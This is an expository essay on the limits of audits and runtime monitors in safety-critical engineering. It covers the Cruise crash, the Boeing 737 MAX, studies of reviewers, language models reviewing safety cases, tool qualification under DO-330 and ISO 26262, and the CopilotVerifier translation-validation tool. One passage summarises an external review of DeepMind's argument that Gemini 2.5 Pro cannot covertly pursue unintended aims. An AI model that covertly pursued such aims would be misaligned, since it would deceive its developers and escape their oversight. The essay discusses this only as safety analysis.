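### Cruise's 2023 crash and its briefings to regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car also hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise said the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and according to Fortune (2024), it pulled over without detecting that it was dragging anyone.

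A fairly simple rule would have prevented the dragging. The car had registered a collision with a pedestrian, so a monitor could have kept it stopped until a person had looked at the camera images. Someone would first have had to decide that this was worth the risk of leaving a stationary car in traffic.

Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated them, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives intended to play a video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it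 learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

In this case, people failed to pass on what the machine had recorded. An automatic feed of crash recordings to the regulator would have made that omission much harder, but a monitor on the car can't check what staff say in a meeting. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that executives took an adversarial approach to regulators and that GM blamed poor leadership.

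Quinn Emanuel's investigation also had limits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it still couldn't establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. It didn't interview the regulators, and it left the safety of the cars to engineering experts. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included GM, and that the findings include nothing about GM's internal discussions. No one worked out exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen that evening. A log of what was on their screens would have settled that, and automatic recording is far better than interviews for such questions.

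### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. False readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

A monitor could easily have caught the false readings. On the Indonesian flight, the two sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees, and Boeing later changed the software to compare them. The design already included a warning for such a disagreement, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, and the company planned to correct it in a later update.

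People had also come close to finding the larger problem before anyone died. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee describes a Boeing engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

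In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. A reviewer who read any one of those documents would therefore have seen only part of the function.

| Failing | Who found it, and when | Could a monitor have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers | Crash investigators, after the death | No, but separate automatic braking could have reduced the harm |
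| Uber had no formal safety plan and supervised its operators poorly | Crash investigators, after the death | Only the operator's inattention |
| Cruise's car moved with a person underneath | Cruise's staff, within a day | Yes, with a rule against moving after hitting a person |
| Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its briefings | Regulators, within about three weeks | No |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | A Boeing engineer raised it about three years before the first crash | Yes, a disagreement in flight, by comparing the two sensors |
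| Nobody passed the simulator result to the FAA | A congressional committee, after both crashes | No |

These cases can't show how often audits work, because an audit that prevents a crash seldom leads to an investigation. They do show that finding a problem isn't enough to get it fixed. In 2015 the engineer asked the question a good auditor would ask, but MCAS still entered service relying on one sensor.

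### How many faults one reader finds

Experiments give a better idea of how much reviewers miss, because the experimenters know most of the faults in advance. In *A partial replication of Thelin et al.’s usage-based reading experiment*, Rainer and Pedersen (2004) gave seven computer science students the design document for a taxi management system, which contained 38 known faults. The students had 2 hours 45 minutes to work through typical uses of the system, such as a driver collecting a passenger, and check whether the design supported each step.

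The students found between 11 and 20 faults each, with an average of about 15. The one with the most experience, including some in industry, found only 14. All seven found the same two faults and missed the same three.

Rainer and Pedersen list how many students found each fault, so we can calculate how smaller teams would have done on average. The last column shows what would happen if all faults were equally easy to find and the readers worked independently.

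| Number of readers | Faults found, out of 38 | Share found | Faults found if all were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 41% | 15 |
| 2 | 23 | 61% | 25 |
| 3 | 28 | 73% | 30 |
| 7 | 35 | 92% | 37 |

The second reader adds about eight faults and the third fewer than five. Teams find slightly fewer faults than the last column predicts because some faults are hard for everyone to find. These included three of the 13 faults that mattered most to users, each found by only one student.

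Professional reviewers may well do better than the students, none of whom had used the document's notation before. But the document was short and the students knew it contained faults, whereas an auditor may be reading a good design. The document may also contain more than the 38 known faults, since two of those were unknown until participants in the original Swedish experiment, which used the same document, found them.

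A monitor couldn't have found any of the 38 faults at that stage, since there was no running system to observe. If the developers had built the system with those faults, a monitor with the right rule for a fault would have caught nearly every occurrence of it. But someone would have had to write that rule without already knowing about the fault, perhaps from the requirements document that the students used.

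### Finding doubts about a particle accelerator

Safety-case reviewers have a harder task than the students did, because they have to find gaps in an argument without a second document to compare it with. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues tested how well people find such gaps in an argument about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The protection system is a kind of runtime monitor. About 4,000 detectors measure particles straying from the beams, and the system has to remove the beams within 400 microseconds of a failure. The worst case is 378 microseconds, made up of 80 for detection, 120 for passing on the signal and 178 for removing the beams.

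A PhD student and three engineers from a safety consultancy wrote a safety case for this system from public documents. For each claim, they looked for defeaters, which are doubts phrased as "unless" clauses. One claim was that certain absorbers can safely take the stray particles. This holds unless the beam is abnormal, for example because its particles are packed more densely than usual. The absorbers' subsystem has no control over that, so a specialist in only one subsystem could easily overlook the doubt. The team met twice a week to look for such connections between subsystems and found six, all while discussing defeaters.

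After 91.9 working days, the safety case contained 105 defeaters, and three senior CERN experts checked them. The experts confirmed ten relevant defeaters that the public documents didn't detail. In seven of these, the risk remained unmitigated as far as the documents showed, and in the other three, the documents didn't explore the hazard.

Viger and colleagues report a precision of 1, because the experts agreed that all 102 defeaters the team had classed as relevant were relevant. The team had found 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, a recall of 0.94. Of the six it missed, it had wrongly dismissed two, treated three as claims and not thought of one.

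That recall is much higher than the students' 41%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The experimenters had a list of faults in the taxi document before the students started. At CERN, a doubt counted as missed only if the experts thought of it, so the calculation omits anything that both groups overlooked. The consultancy had also audited parts of the system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, which gave it a head start. The public documents don't necessarily cover everything CERN knows, either. The experts could explain how the system dealt with three other hazards that the team had thought unexplored.

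The study also suggests a sensible way to divide the work, in which people must identify the doubts but a machine can monitor them. The team proposed measurements that would show whether the remaining doubts were becoming real problems, and CERN replied that its existing analysis system already tracked these measurements.

Outside reviewers can also find that an argument doesn't support its conclusion, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. A central premise of the argument is that the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight prevents less skilled people from causing severe harm.

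The reviewers found counterexamples in recent history to a premise of DeepMind's safety case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples. The safety case also didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether the system included tools that the model could use.

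The review took six people about a day a week for three months. DeepMind may have meant the safety case only as research, in which case some of the criticism is harsh. But the flaws were in the definitions and premises, so observing the model would not have revealed them.

### How often reviewers agree

If two competent reviewers disagree about a document, at least one is wrong or the question has no clear answer. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters written by a language model, some about a car's adaptive cruise control and the rest about CERN's protection system. The experts gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it identified the flaw, the place in the argument and the reason for concern.

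On the reasons for concern about the cruise control, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. That sounds moderate, but both of them awarded 2 points most of the time. Two people who handed out scores at random in the same proportions would agree on about 57%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this case kappa is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02. Across all six comparisons, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

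Kappa can understate agreement when most scores are the same, and the experts were judging how specific a machine-written doubt was, not whether a car was safe to sell. They might agree more about serious flaws. Still, they were specialists using an explicit scoring scheme, and on one of the six comparisons they agreed about as much as would be expected by chance.

Reviewers of real safety arguments also miss different flaws. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon discusses a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. The most common, with 16 instances, was giving reasons that didn't support the claim, followed by ambiguous or misleading language with ten. Two reviewers each missed some fallacies that the other flagged.

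An automatic proof checker wouldn't have helped much, because none of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly a matter of logical form. Graydon gives the example of a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a program will prove that Desert Bank is next to a river. It would also accept a time limit for a task "because of unit test results", although tests can't establish such a limit. The same problem limits what Rushby can achieve by writing each step of a safety case as a theorem. A prover can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person still has to notice when a word changes meaning or the evidence is of the wrong kind.

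Reviewers' expertise varies, and they may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A written record would at least let someone check how hard they had looked. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers and found that practitioners document defeaters poorly and inconsistently. If an organisation doesn't record who raised a doubt and why someone dismissed it, the next auditor can't tell whether the dismissal was careful. A monitor does better here because it can log every check it makes.

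### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Finding flaws in a safety case is useful only if safety cases improve safety, and there is little evidence that they do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence base "poor" in *Safety Cases*, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. Most of the evidence consists of interviews with practitioners and accounts of successful projects, which might have gone just as well without a safety case.

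Better evidence would be expensive. A controlled experiment would need two teams to develop the same aircraft, one with a safety case and one without, and no company is likely to pay for that. Comparing existing projects is difficult because companies keep their safety cases confidential and the systems differ so much. Habli and colleagues stress that the same problem affects most safety activities, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. But some critics suspect that safety cases do harm by encouraging engineers to look for confirmation that a system is safe. Safety cases also take time that could be spent on other work.

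Their paper suggests that the manual work in safety cases, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may be what makes engineers understand their system. If so, automating that work would remove much of the benefit, even if the resulting document were equally good.

Some researchers have tried to calculate whether the argument is strong enough instead of leaving that final decision to human judgement. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods. The proposers had tested only two of them empirically, and Graydon and Holloway found that nine could give implausible results.

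In one method's worked example, confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof that the code meets it. If the proof is perfect and scores 1, but the specification is certainly wrong and scores 0, equal weights give a confidence of 0.5. A reviewer who understood the argument would give it zero, because the computation is certain to do the wrong thing.

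### Language models as reviewers

Language models could take over some of the reading, and several research groups have tested this. This would automate the audit rather than replace it with runtime verification, but it would affect how much work is left for people.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established criteria for reviewing safety cases into formal rules and included them in the instructions for four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed safety cases from healthcare, cars and computing, identified problems and suggested corrections. Most of the models did fairly well when the researchers assessed their reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes invented problems, and some of their comments were too general to help the safety case's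 writers. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers still have to refine the results.

Those models came out between May 2024 and April 2025. Current ones are much stronger, so they probably make fewer of these mistakes. The way researchers measure success is a more lasting problem. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on using language models in this field, and eight included some test of whether the idea worked. In one of the eight, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified.

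Such a score may be too high or too low. Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, warn that the examples in these tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have reproduced them. The score may be too low because comparing a model's answers with a human list gives it no credit for valid doubts that the people missed. The examples were also small compared with the safety case for a real aircraft.

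Rohlinger and colleagues automated a narrower task, scoring the defeaters on which the two experts had often disagreed. They trained their program on the cases where the experts agreed, which were presumably the easier ones, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best possible score. The program removes the inconsistency between reviewers, but its high score shows only that it imitates the experts' shared judgement, which may have been wrong.

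The usual answer to these doubts is to have a person supervise the model. Graydon and Lehman object that supervising a review is a different task from doing one, and that nobody has measured how well people supervise. A reviewer who receives a fluent list of 20 problems may check only those and not look for others. They suggest comparing the models with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers.

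Even a better model couldn't have found Boeing's simulator result by reading the documents the FAA received if the result wasn't in them. A human auditor might have heard about it by talking to the test pilots.

### What a second check adds

Uber's operator had a monitor's job, watching for rare failures in a system that usually worked. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed route. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. A program that monitors the road or the operator doesn't have this tendency.

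According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with that much material may check the argument's presentation and skip its substance. They also tend to know less about the system than its developers do, which makes it tempting to defer to the developers. A runtime monitor should therefore do better than a person at any check that can be stated precisely and must be repeated thousands of times.

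An auditor, though, can ask to see a safety plan, question a hazard list and talk to a test pilot about a worrying simulator session, all within a single week, and no monitor does any of this. The auditor may well miss something, but another auditor will miss partly different things. Copies of a monitor all have the same gaps, so 10,000 cars can run the same incomplete rule without any of them reporting a problem. A second copy of a monitor guards against a broken circuit but finds no new kinds of fault, whereas a second student reading the taxi document found about eight more.

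## How is a runtime checker itself qualified?

Every copy of a monitor has the same programming mistakes and the same gaps in its rule. If the software that turns the rule into code introduces an error, every car or aircraft using the monitor carries that error, and it may not appear in the logs. A certifier who relies on the monitor therefore needs evidence that it works. The evidence required depends mainly on whether the monitor runs on board the vehicle.

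An onboard monitor is part of the product, so it has to meet the product's standard, such as DO-178C in an aircraft. The generator that writes the monitor's code and a program that only checks logs after a test both stay on the ground and are tools. Engineers qualify a tool by showing that people can trust its output enough to skip work they would otherwise do or check.

### A monitor on board is part of the product

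Torens and colleagues propose monitors for air taxis partly so that developers can build complicated functions to a lower integrity level. Even a small monitor, or one that only observes, must still meet the highest level that the function requires. If a failure of collision avoidance could be catastrophic, its monitor is Level A software.

Besides having correct code, a monitor should survive the faults that disable the system it monitors, as Goodloe points out. If the two share memory, a program that writes to the wrong address can corrupt both. The Copilot group has therefore tried running monitors under ARINC 653, an avionics standard for operating systems that reserve memory and processor time for each partition. Partitioning also protects the flight software, because a monitor that overruns its time can't delay anything outside its partition. Partitions don't help if the processor fails,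 and Goodloe expects the most reliable systems to need duplicate hardware.

Monitors can also conflict with each other. One might command a climb to avoid another aircraft while a second commands a descent to stay below an altitude limit. Someone has to verify that such responses are safe in combination, and Goodloe's group had no general theory for showing that monitors do not harm the system they monitor.

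### How aviation grades a tool

The aviation industry published DO-330, its guidance on tool qualification, together with DO-178C in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-330 as an acceptable method. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A team that reviews and tests generated code as it would handwritten code does not need to qualify the generator.

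For other cases, DO-178C has three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to drop or reduce some other activity.
- Criterion 3: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

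The criterion and the software's integrity level together determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The levels require very different amounts of work. *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* (Lawford) lists 14 objectives for TQL-5 and 24 more for TQL-4. At TQL-5, the tool's users can do all the work themselves. They write down what they need the tool to do, install it, and use reviews and tests to show that it meets those needs. They need no data from the tool's developer, according to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013). TQL-4 requires documents describing every function in the tool, which usually only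 the developer has. Pothon compares the effort for a code generator to that of developing the airborne software itself.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what its users claim. Pothon explains that criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C relies on a series of filters to catch errors, and using a tool under criterion 2 removes one. Suppose a program contains 100 errors, an automatic checker catches 90% of them, and a human review catches 60% of those that remain. Four errors get through, but ten would without the review, even though the checker is much better than the reviewers.

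Pothon also describes a gradual way to replace some human checking with a tool. A team first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and continues all its other verification. If the records show that one of those activities has never found an error, the team can propose dropping it and use the records to help qualify the tool at TQL-4. However, reviewers may find nothing because they were careless, not because the review is unnecessary. The students who read the taxi design missed most of its known faults. Planting a few known errors would help show whether the reviewers are catching what they should.

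### How the car standard grades a tool

Under ISO 26262, engineers first assess a tool's impact. They choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. They then assess how likely the development process is to prevent or detect a wrong output, choosing TD1 for high confidence that it will, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 in all other cases.

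These two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL). A tool with TI1 or TD1 is TCL1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3. For TCL2 and TCL3, itemis lists four qualification methods: experience from earlier use, evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. The choice of method depends on both the TCL and the ASIL.

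The aviation and car scales run in opposite directions, and they can also require different amounts of qualification for the same tool. Lawford classifies one code generator as TQL-1, which requires the most demanding qualification, for the most critical aviation software, and as TCL1, which requires none, for the most critical car software. The car classification assumes high confidence that other steps will prevent or catch the generator's errors.

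Three examples show how the classification depends on use. The last two involve the same program, which reads recordings of test runs and reports whether the system responded in time.

| Use of the tool | DO-330, Level A | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Generate an on-board monitor's code, which nobody then reviews | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TI2; TCL1 if later tests would almost certainly expose a faulty monitor, otherwise TCL2 or TCL3 |
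| Check test logs in place of a person | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2; TCL2 if a separate code review would probably catch what the tool misses |
| Check test logs, and use the clean results to drop that code review | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TI2; TCL3 if nothing else would catch what the tool misses |

Dropping the human review makes the tool harder to qualify under both standards. Aviation has an explicit criterion for this. In the car standard, the review is one of the measures that might catch the tool's mistakes, so dropping it lowers confidence in error detection. Siemens notes that the tool confidence level (TCL) depends on both the tool and how people use it. Aviation goes further, since Pothon explains that a qualification applies only to the specific system whose certification plan names the tool. A vendor can supply evidence that several customers reuse, but it can't sell a log checker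 as already qualified.

### RTLola against DO-178C

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, the research centre CISPA and the air-taxi company Volocopter examined how a monitor generated from RTLola could meet DO-178C. They treat the English requirements as high-level requirements and the RTLola rules as low-level requirements. A compiler then generates Rust code from the rules. They list 16 objectives and explain why the monitor could meet each one, with reasons that fall into three groups.

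| Main reason given | Objectives |
|---|---|
| The compiler does the work (8) | The source code exists, complies with the low-level requirements, is verifiable, conforms to standards, is traceable, and is accurate and consistent; the executable code complies with the low-level requirements; the low-level requirements are verifiable |
| The language is formal (4) | Development standards exist; the low-level requirements exist, are accurate and consistent, and conform to standards |
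| People do traditional work (4) | They write the high-level requirements, link the low-level ones to them with ID numbers, keep baselines, and archive the compiler |

Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at Level A, so the list covers less than a quarter of them. Only 12 of the listed objectives, about one in six of the 71, depend on the formal language or the compiler. The list has no objectives for checking that the high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements, for measuring test coverage or for quality assurance. The credit would also apply only to the monitor's own code, so even if regulators accepted all 16 arguments, the developers of the monitored software would have no less work to do.

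Some of the 12 arguments are weaker than they look. A formal language makes each low-level requirement unambiguous but doesn't make it accurate, and the objective requires both. For example, a rule that raises an alarm only when conditions are safe is still unambiguous. The argument for six objectives is that "automated compilation ensures compliance", which is true only if the compiler is correct.

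According to Pothon, users of a qualified code generator may claim credit for the first six objectives in DO-178C's table on source code, as long as they check that the generator processed every input file. Torens and colleagues cite automatic compilation for five of those six, but their compiler isn't qualified. Pothon adds that even with a qualified generator, engineers can analyse worst-case execution time and stack use only once the code exists. For the objective that includes execution time, Torens and colleagues offer an analysis of memory use and protection against overflow, but no timing analysis.

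They identify the compiler as a criterion 1 tool and leave the details of qualifying it to future work. Instead, they develop a traditional verification route, in which people review and test the generated code without any special credit for how it was produced. Compiling the Rust to machine code also requires a trusted compiler, and for that they point to certified compilers, including a recent one for Rust.

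Their own compiler is designed to make code review easier. It writes the relevant RTLola rule in a comment above each piece of code and draws two diagrams, one showing which rules depend on each other and one showing which functions call each other. If an alarm rule depends on a distance and a bearing error, for example, its function should look up exactly those two values. A reviewer can check this quickly by comparing the diagrams, but still has to compare each comment with the code below it, because the compiler could write a correct comment above incorrect code.

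### Proving one translation at a time

Another approach is to leave the compiler unqualified and check everything it produces. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes CopilotVerifier, a program that tries to prove that the C code generated from a Copilot specification behaves exactly as the specification requires.

The more ambitious alternative is to prove the whole compiler correct. Researchers have done this for CompCert, which compiles C, and for Vélus, which compiles Lustre, a stream language that influenced Copilot. Such a proof covers every program the compiler translates. But people have to write much of it by hand, and these projects have tended to take several people several years.

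CopilotVerifier uses translation validation. The ordinary compiler runs first, and the verifier then tries to prove that the output of that run matches its input. A compiler bug matters only if it affects the monitor being compiled, and in that case the proof should fail. However, engineers have to rerun the verifier for each new monitor and after each change.

The project took just under a year. The developers wrote 1,854 lines for the verifier and added 871 to an existing Copilot library. They kept the verifier small by building on existing tools for analysing C programs and solving logical formulas. In an earlier attempt, each generated C function came with a contract stating what the function should calculate, and a separate program had to prove that the function met it. People sometimes had to edit the contracts by hand.

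Translation validation could also make qualification much easier. Copilot's compiler would need TQL-1 for a Level A monitor if nobody checked its output, but it may need no qualification if CopilotVerifier checks every output. CopilotVerifier can miss an error but can't insert one, so it would need only TQL-5. If the team also used the proof to drop unit tests, which is Lawford's example of criterion 2, CopilotVerifier would need TQL-4.

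This reasoning holds only if a single mistake can't affect both tools, a condition Pothon discusses for any qualified tool that checks an unqualified one. Copilot's compiler and CopilotVerifier share their first step, which expands the specification into a simpler internal form. An error there would affect both, and the proof could still succeed.

### The proof for the thermostat

Copilot's thermostat, which averages the last five temperatures, shows how the proof works. The C program keeps the temperatures in a five-slot array, with an index that marks the oldest. Each new reading overwrites the oldest one, and the index moves to the next slot. The specification defines an endless stream of temperatures and refers to five consecutive values in it, without an array or index.

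| | Five values in the specification | C array, slots 0 to 4 | Index of the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 0 |
| After a reading of 38.2 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 1 |
| After a reading of 5.9 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2, 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 2 |

The lists look different, but they match if one reads the array from the oldest slot and continues from slot 4 back to slot 0. In symbols, where s is the stream, n is the number of steps so far and i runs from 0 to 4:

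s(n + i) = array[(index + i) mod 5]

CopilotVerifier has to prove three things about this relation:

1. It holds at the start.
2. If it holds before a step, it also holds after that step.
3. At every step, both versions switch the heating on or off in the same circumstances and pass on the same average.

Together these show that the relation is a bisimulation, so the two systems can match each other's steps indefinitely with the same visible behaviour.

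To check the step from one state to the next, the verifier uses symbols in place of temperatures. It assumes that the specification and the C code hold the same unknown values a, b, c, d and e, and then gives both a new reading f. The specification now refers to b, c, d, e and f. The verifier works out what the C code does to its array, then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to search for values that would make the array differ from the specification's list. If there are none, the step is correct for every possible temperature.

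The thermostat needs five such proofs for the start and 44 for the step. Thirty of the 44 show that the program never reads or writes outside the array, ten compare values, and four concern the heating commands. Testing every possible input would be much slower. Each reading is one byte with 256 possible values, so there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of five readings. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take nearly 13 days.

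The proof doesn't show that the thermostat is well designed. The specification and the C code both check the average before adding the newest reading, so a sudden rise in temperature can affect the heating only at the next step. If the program runs once a minute, the heating responds a minute later than it could. CopilotVerifier confirms that the delay is the same in both, but a reviewer has to decide whether it was intended.

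The drone monitor that warns of other aircraft is more complicated but needs only one substantial proof, that the alarm goes off exactly when the specification requires. The solver finds it in less than a second, partly because the verifier normally checks only that both versions perform the same decimal calculations in the same order, without examining the results. If rounding errors delayed an alarm, they would delay it in both versions, and the proof would still succeed.

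### Bugs in Copilot and flights at NASA

When the developers ran CopilotVerifier on the examples in Copilot's test suite, it exposed several bugs in Copilot. The paper cites eight bug reports from 2021 and 2022. Two concern unsafe use of memory, four concern incorrect C code, and two concern differences between what Copilot and C calculate.

One of these differences involved the signum function, which should return −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. In the generated C code, it returned 1 for zero. A monitor that used this function on vertical speed would have treated level flight as a climb. Random tests could easily miss the error, because a randomly chosen decimal number is almost never exactly zero.

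Copilot had already been through other checks. Goodloe describes a program that generated random specifications, ran each one in Copilot's interpreter and as a compiled monitor, and compared the results. It found a number of bugs during early development. A separate analysis tool later found a division by zero. Each method found faults that earlier ones had missed, so the eight reports give little idea of how many remain. The developers have fixed all eight. Pothon notes that DO-330 requires users of any tool with known problems to analyse how those problems might affect them, even at TQL-5.

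Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with monitors that CopilotVerifier checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the team provided:

- CopilotVerifier's proof that the C code matched the specification.
- Evidence from random tests and measurements that the monitors used limited time and memory.
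- Evidence from random tests that they would not crash.

Only the first of these is a proof. The timing evidence is the longest time observed, which isn't a guaranteed limit. The flights were also experimental. Copilot's developers follow NASA's rules for Class D (research) software, and the code Copilot generates has supported missions in the more critical Class C. This experience is useful but falls well short of certifying a Level A monitor for an airliner.

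### What the proof takes for granted

The proof connects the expanded specification to LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form that the C compiler Clang produces before machine code. Anything the proof doesn't cover, including the tools used to build it, still needs to be justified in some other way.

| What people must trust | What could go wrong | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| Clang | It translates the C code wrongly | Extensive testing; the generated C is simple |
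| The model of LLVM | It gives an instruction the wrong meaning | Tests of a related tool on many competition problems |
| The encoding of Copilot's semantics | It misstates what a specification means | Careful engineering and manual comparison with the interpreter |
| The user's trigger functions | They crash or overwrite the monitor's memory | Whatever checks the user makes |
| Compiler optimisation | The code that flies behaves differently from the code in the proof | Clang's general reliability |
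| The user's stated assumptions | They are false | The user's judgement |

CopilotVerifier always runs Clang with optimisation turned off. At higher settings, for example, Clang replaces a one-element array with a simple variable, and the verifier can no longer match it to the specification. Engineers may still optimise the version they install, so the program that flies may differ slightly from the one that was verified. Tests of the final executable cover part of this gap. CompCert could close it, but when the developers tried it, it did not support many of the processors that Copilot's users needed. It now supports more, and the developers plan to try it again.

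A trigger function is the code that responds to an alarm, for example by sounding a warning. CopilotVerifier replaces these functions with stand-ins, so the proof shows that the monitor calls the right function with the right values, but not that the warning reaches anyone. On the Airbus A340 whose feed tanks ran dry, the fuel warnings most probably failed on their way to the cockpit.

An auditor can easily overlook the assumptions behind a proof. If a monitor adds 1 to a 32-bit number that is already at its maximum, the result overflows. CopilotVerifier normally does not prove such a monitor safe. But if the user states that the number never reaches its maximum, the verifier assumes this without checking it. Another setting makes the verifier prove only that the C code fails on exactly the same inputs as the specification. An auditor who read "proof successful" without checking the settings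 might wrongly conclude that the monitor couldn't crash.

The paper's list of trusted components leaves out the SMT solver, although every part of the proof depends on the solver's answers. *Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* reports that the major solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code and describes traditional qualification as infeasible for them, since people still find bugs in mature solvers.

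It proposes that the solver supply a certificate with each answer. If the solver reports that a formula can be true, the certificate is a set of values that make it true. If it reports that the formula can't be true, the certificate is a step-by-step proof. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, so a far smaller program can do it, and only that program needs to be trustworthy.

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a trial of this idea from 2014 to 2016, in which Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. In the resulting report, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) also investigated whether engineers could qualify a small certificate checker instead of Kind 2 itself.

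If a checker produces no certificates, engineers can test whether it interprets its input language correctly. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) does this for Simulink, a graphical language widely used to design control software. It treats its test suite as a kind of qualification kit that is unusually precise about numerical behaviour but covers a limited set of features. Such precise tests are useful for finding errors like mishandling the signum of 0.

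### Who checks the last checker?

A monitor checks the drone, CopilotVerifier checks the monitor, and a certificate checker could check the solver behind CopilotVerifier. The certificate checker would itself fall under DO-330's rule for tools that help qualify other tools. A helper tool that could insert an error needs the same qualification level as the tool it supports, while one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5, however critical the aircraft software is. TQL-5 requires people to write down what the tool must do, review that description and test the tool against it. The chain of checkers is therefore short and ends with human review and testing.

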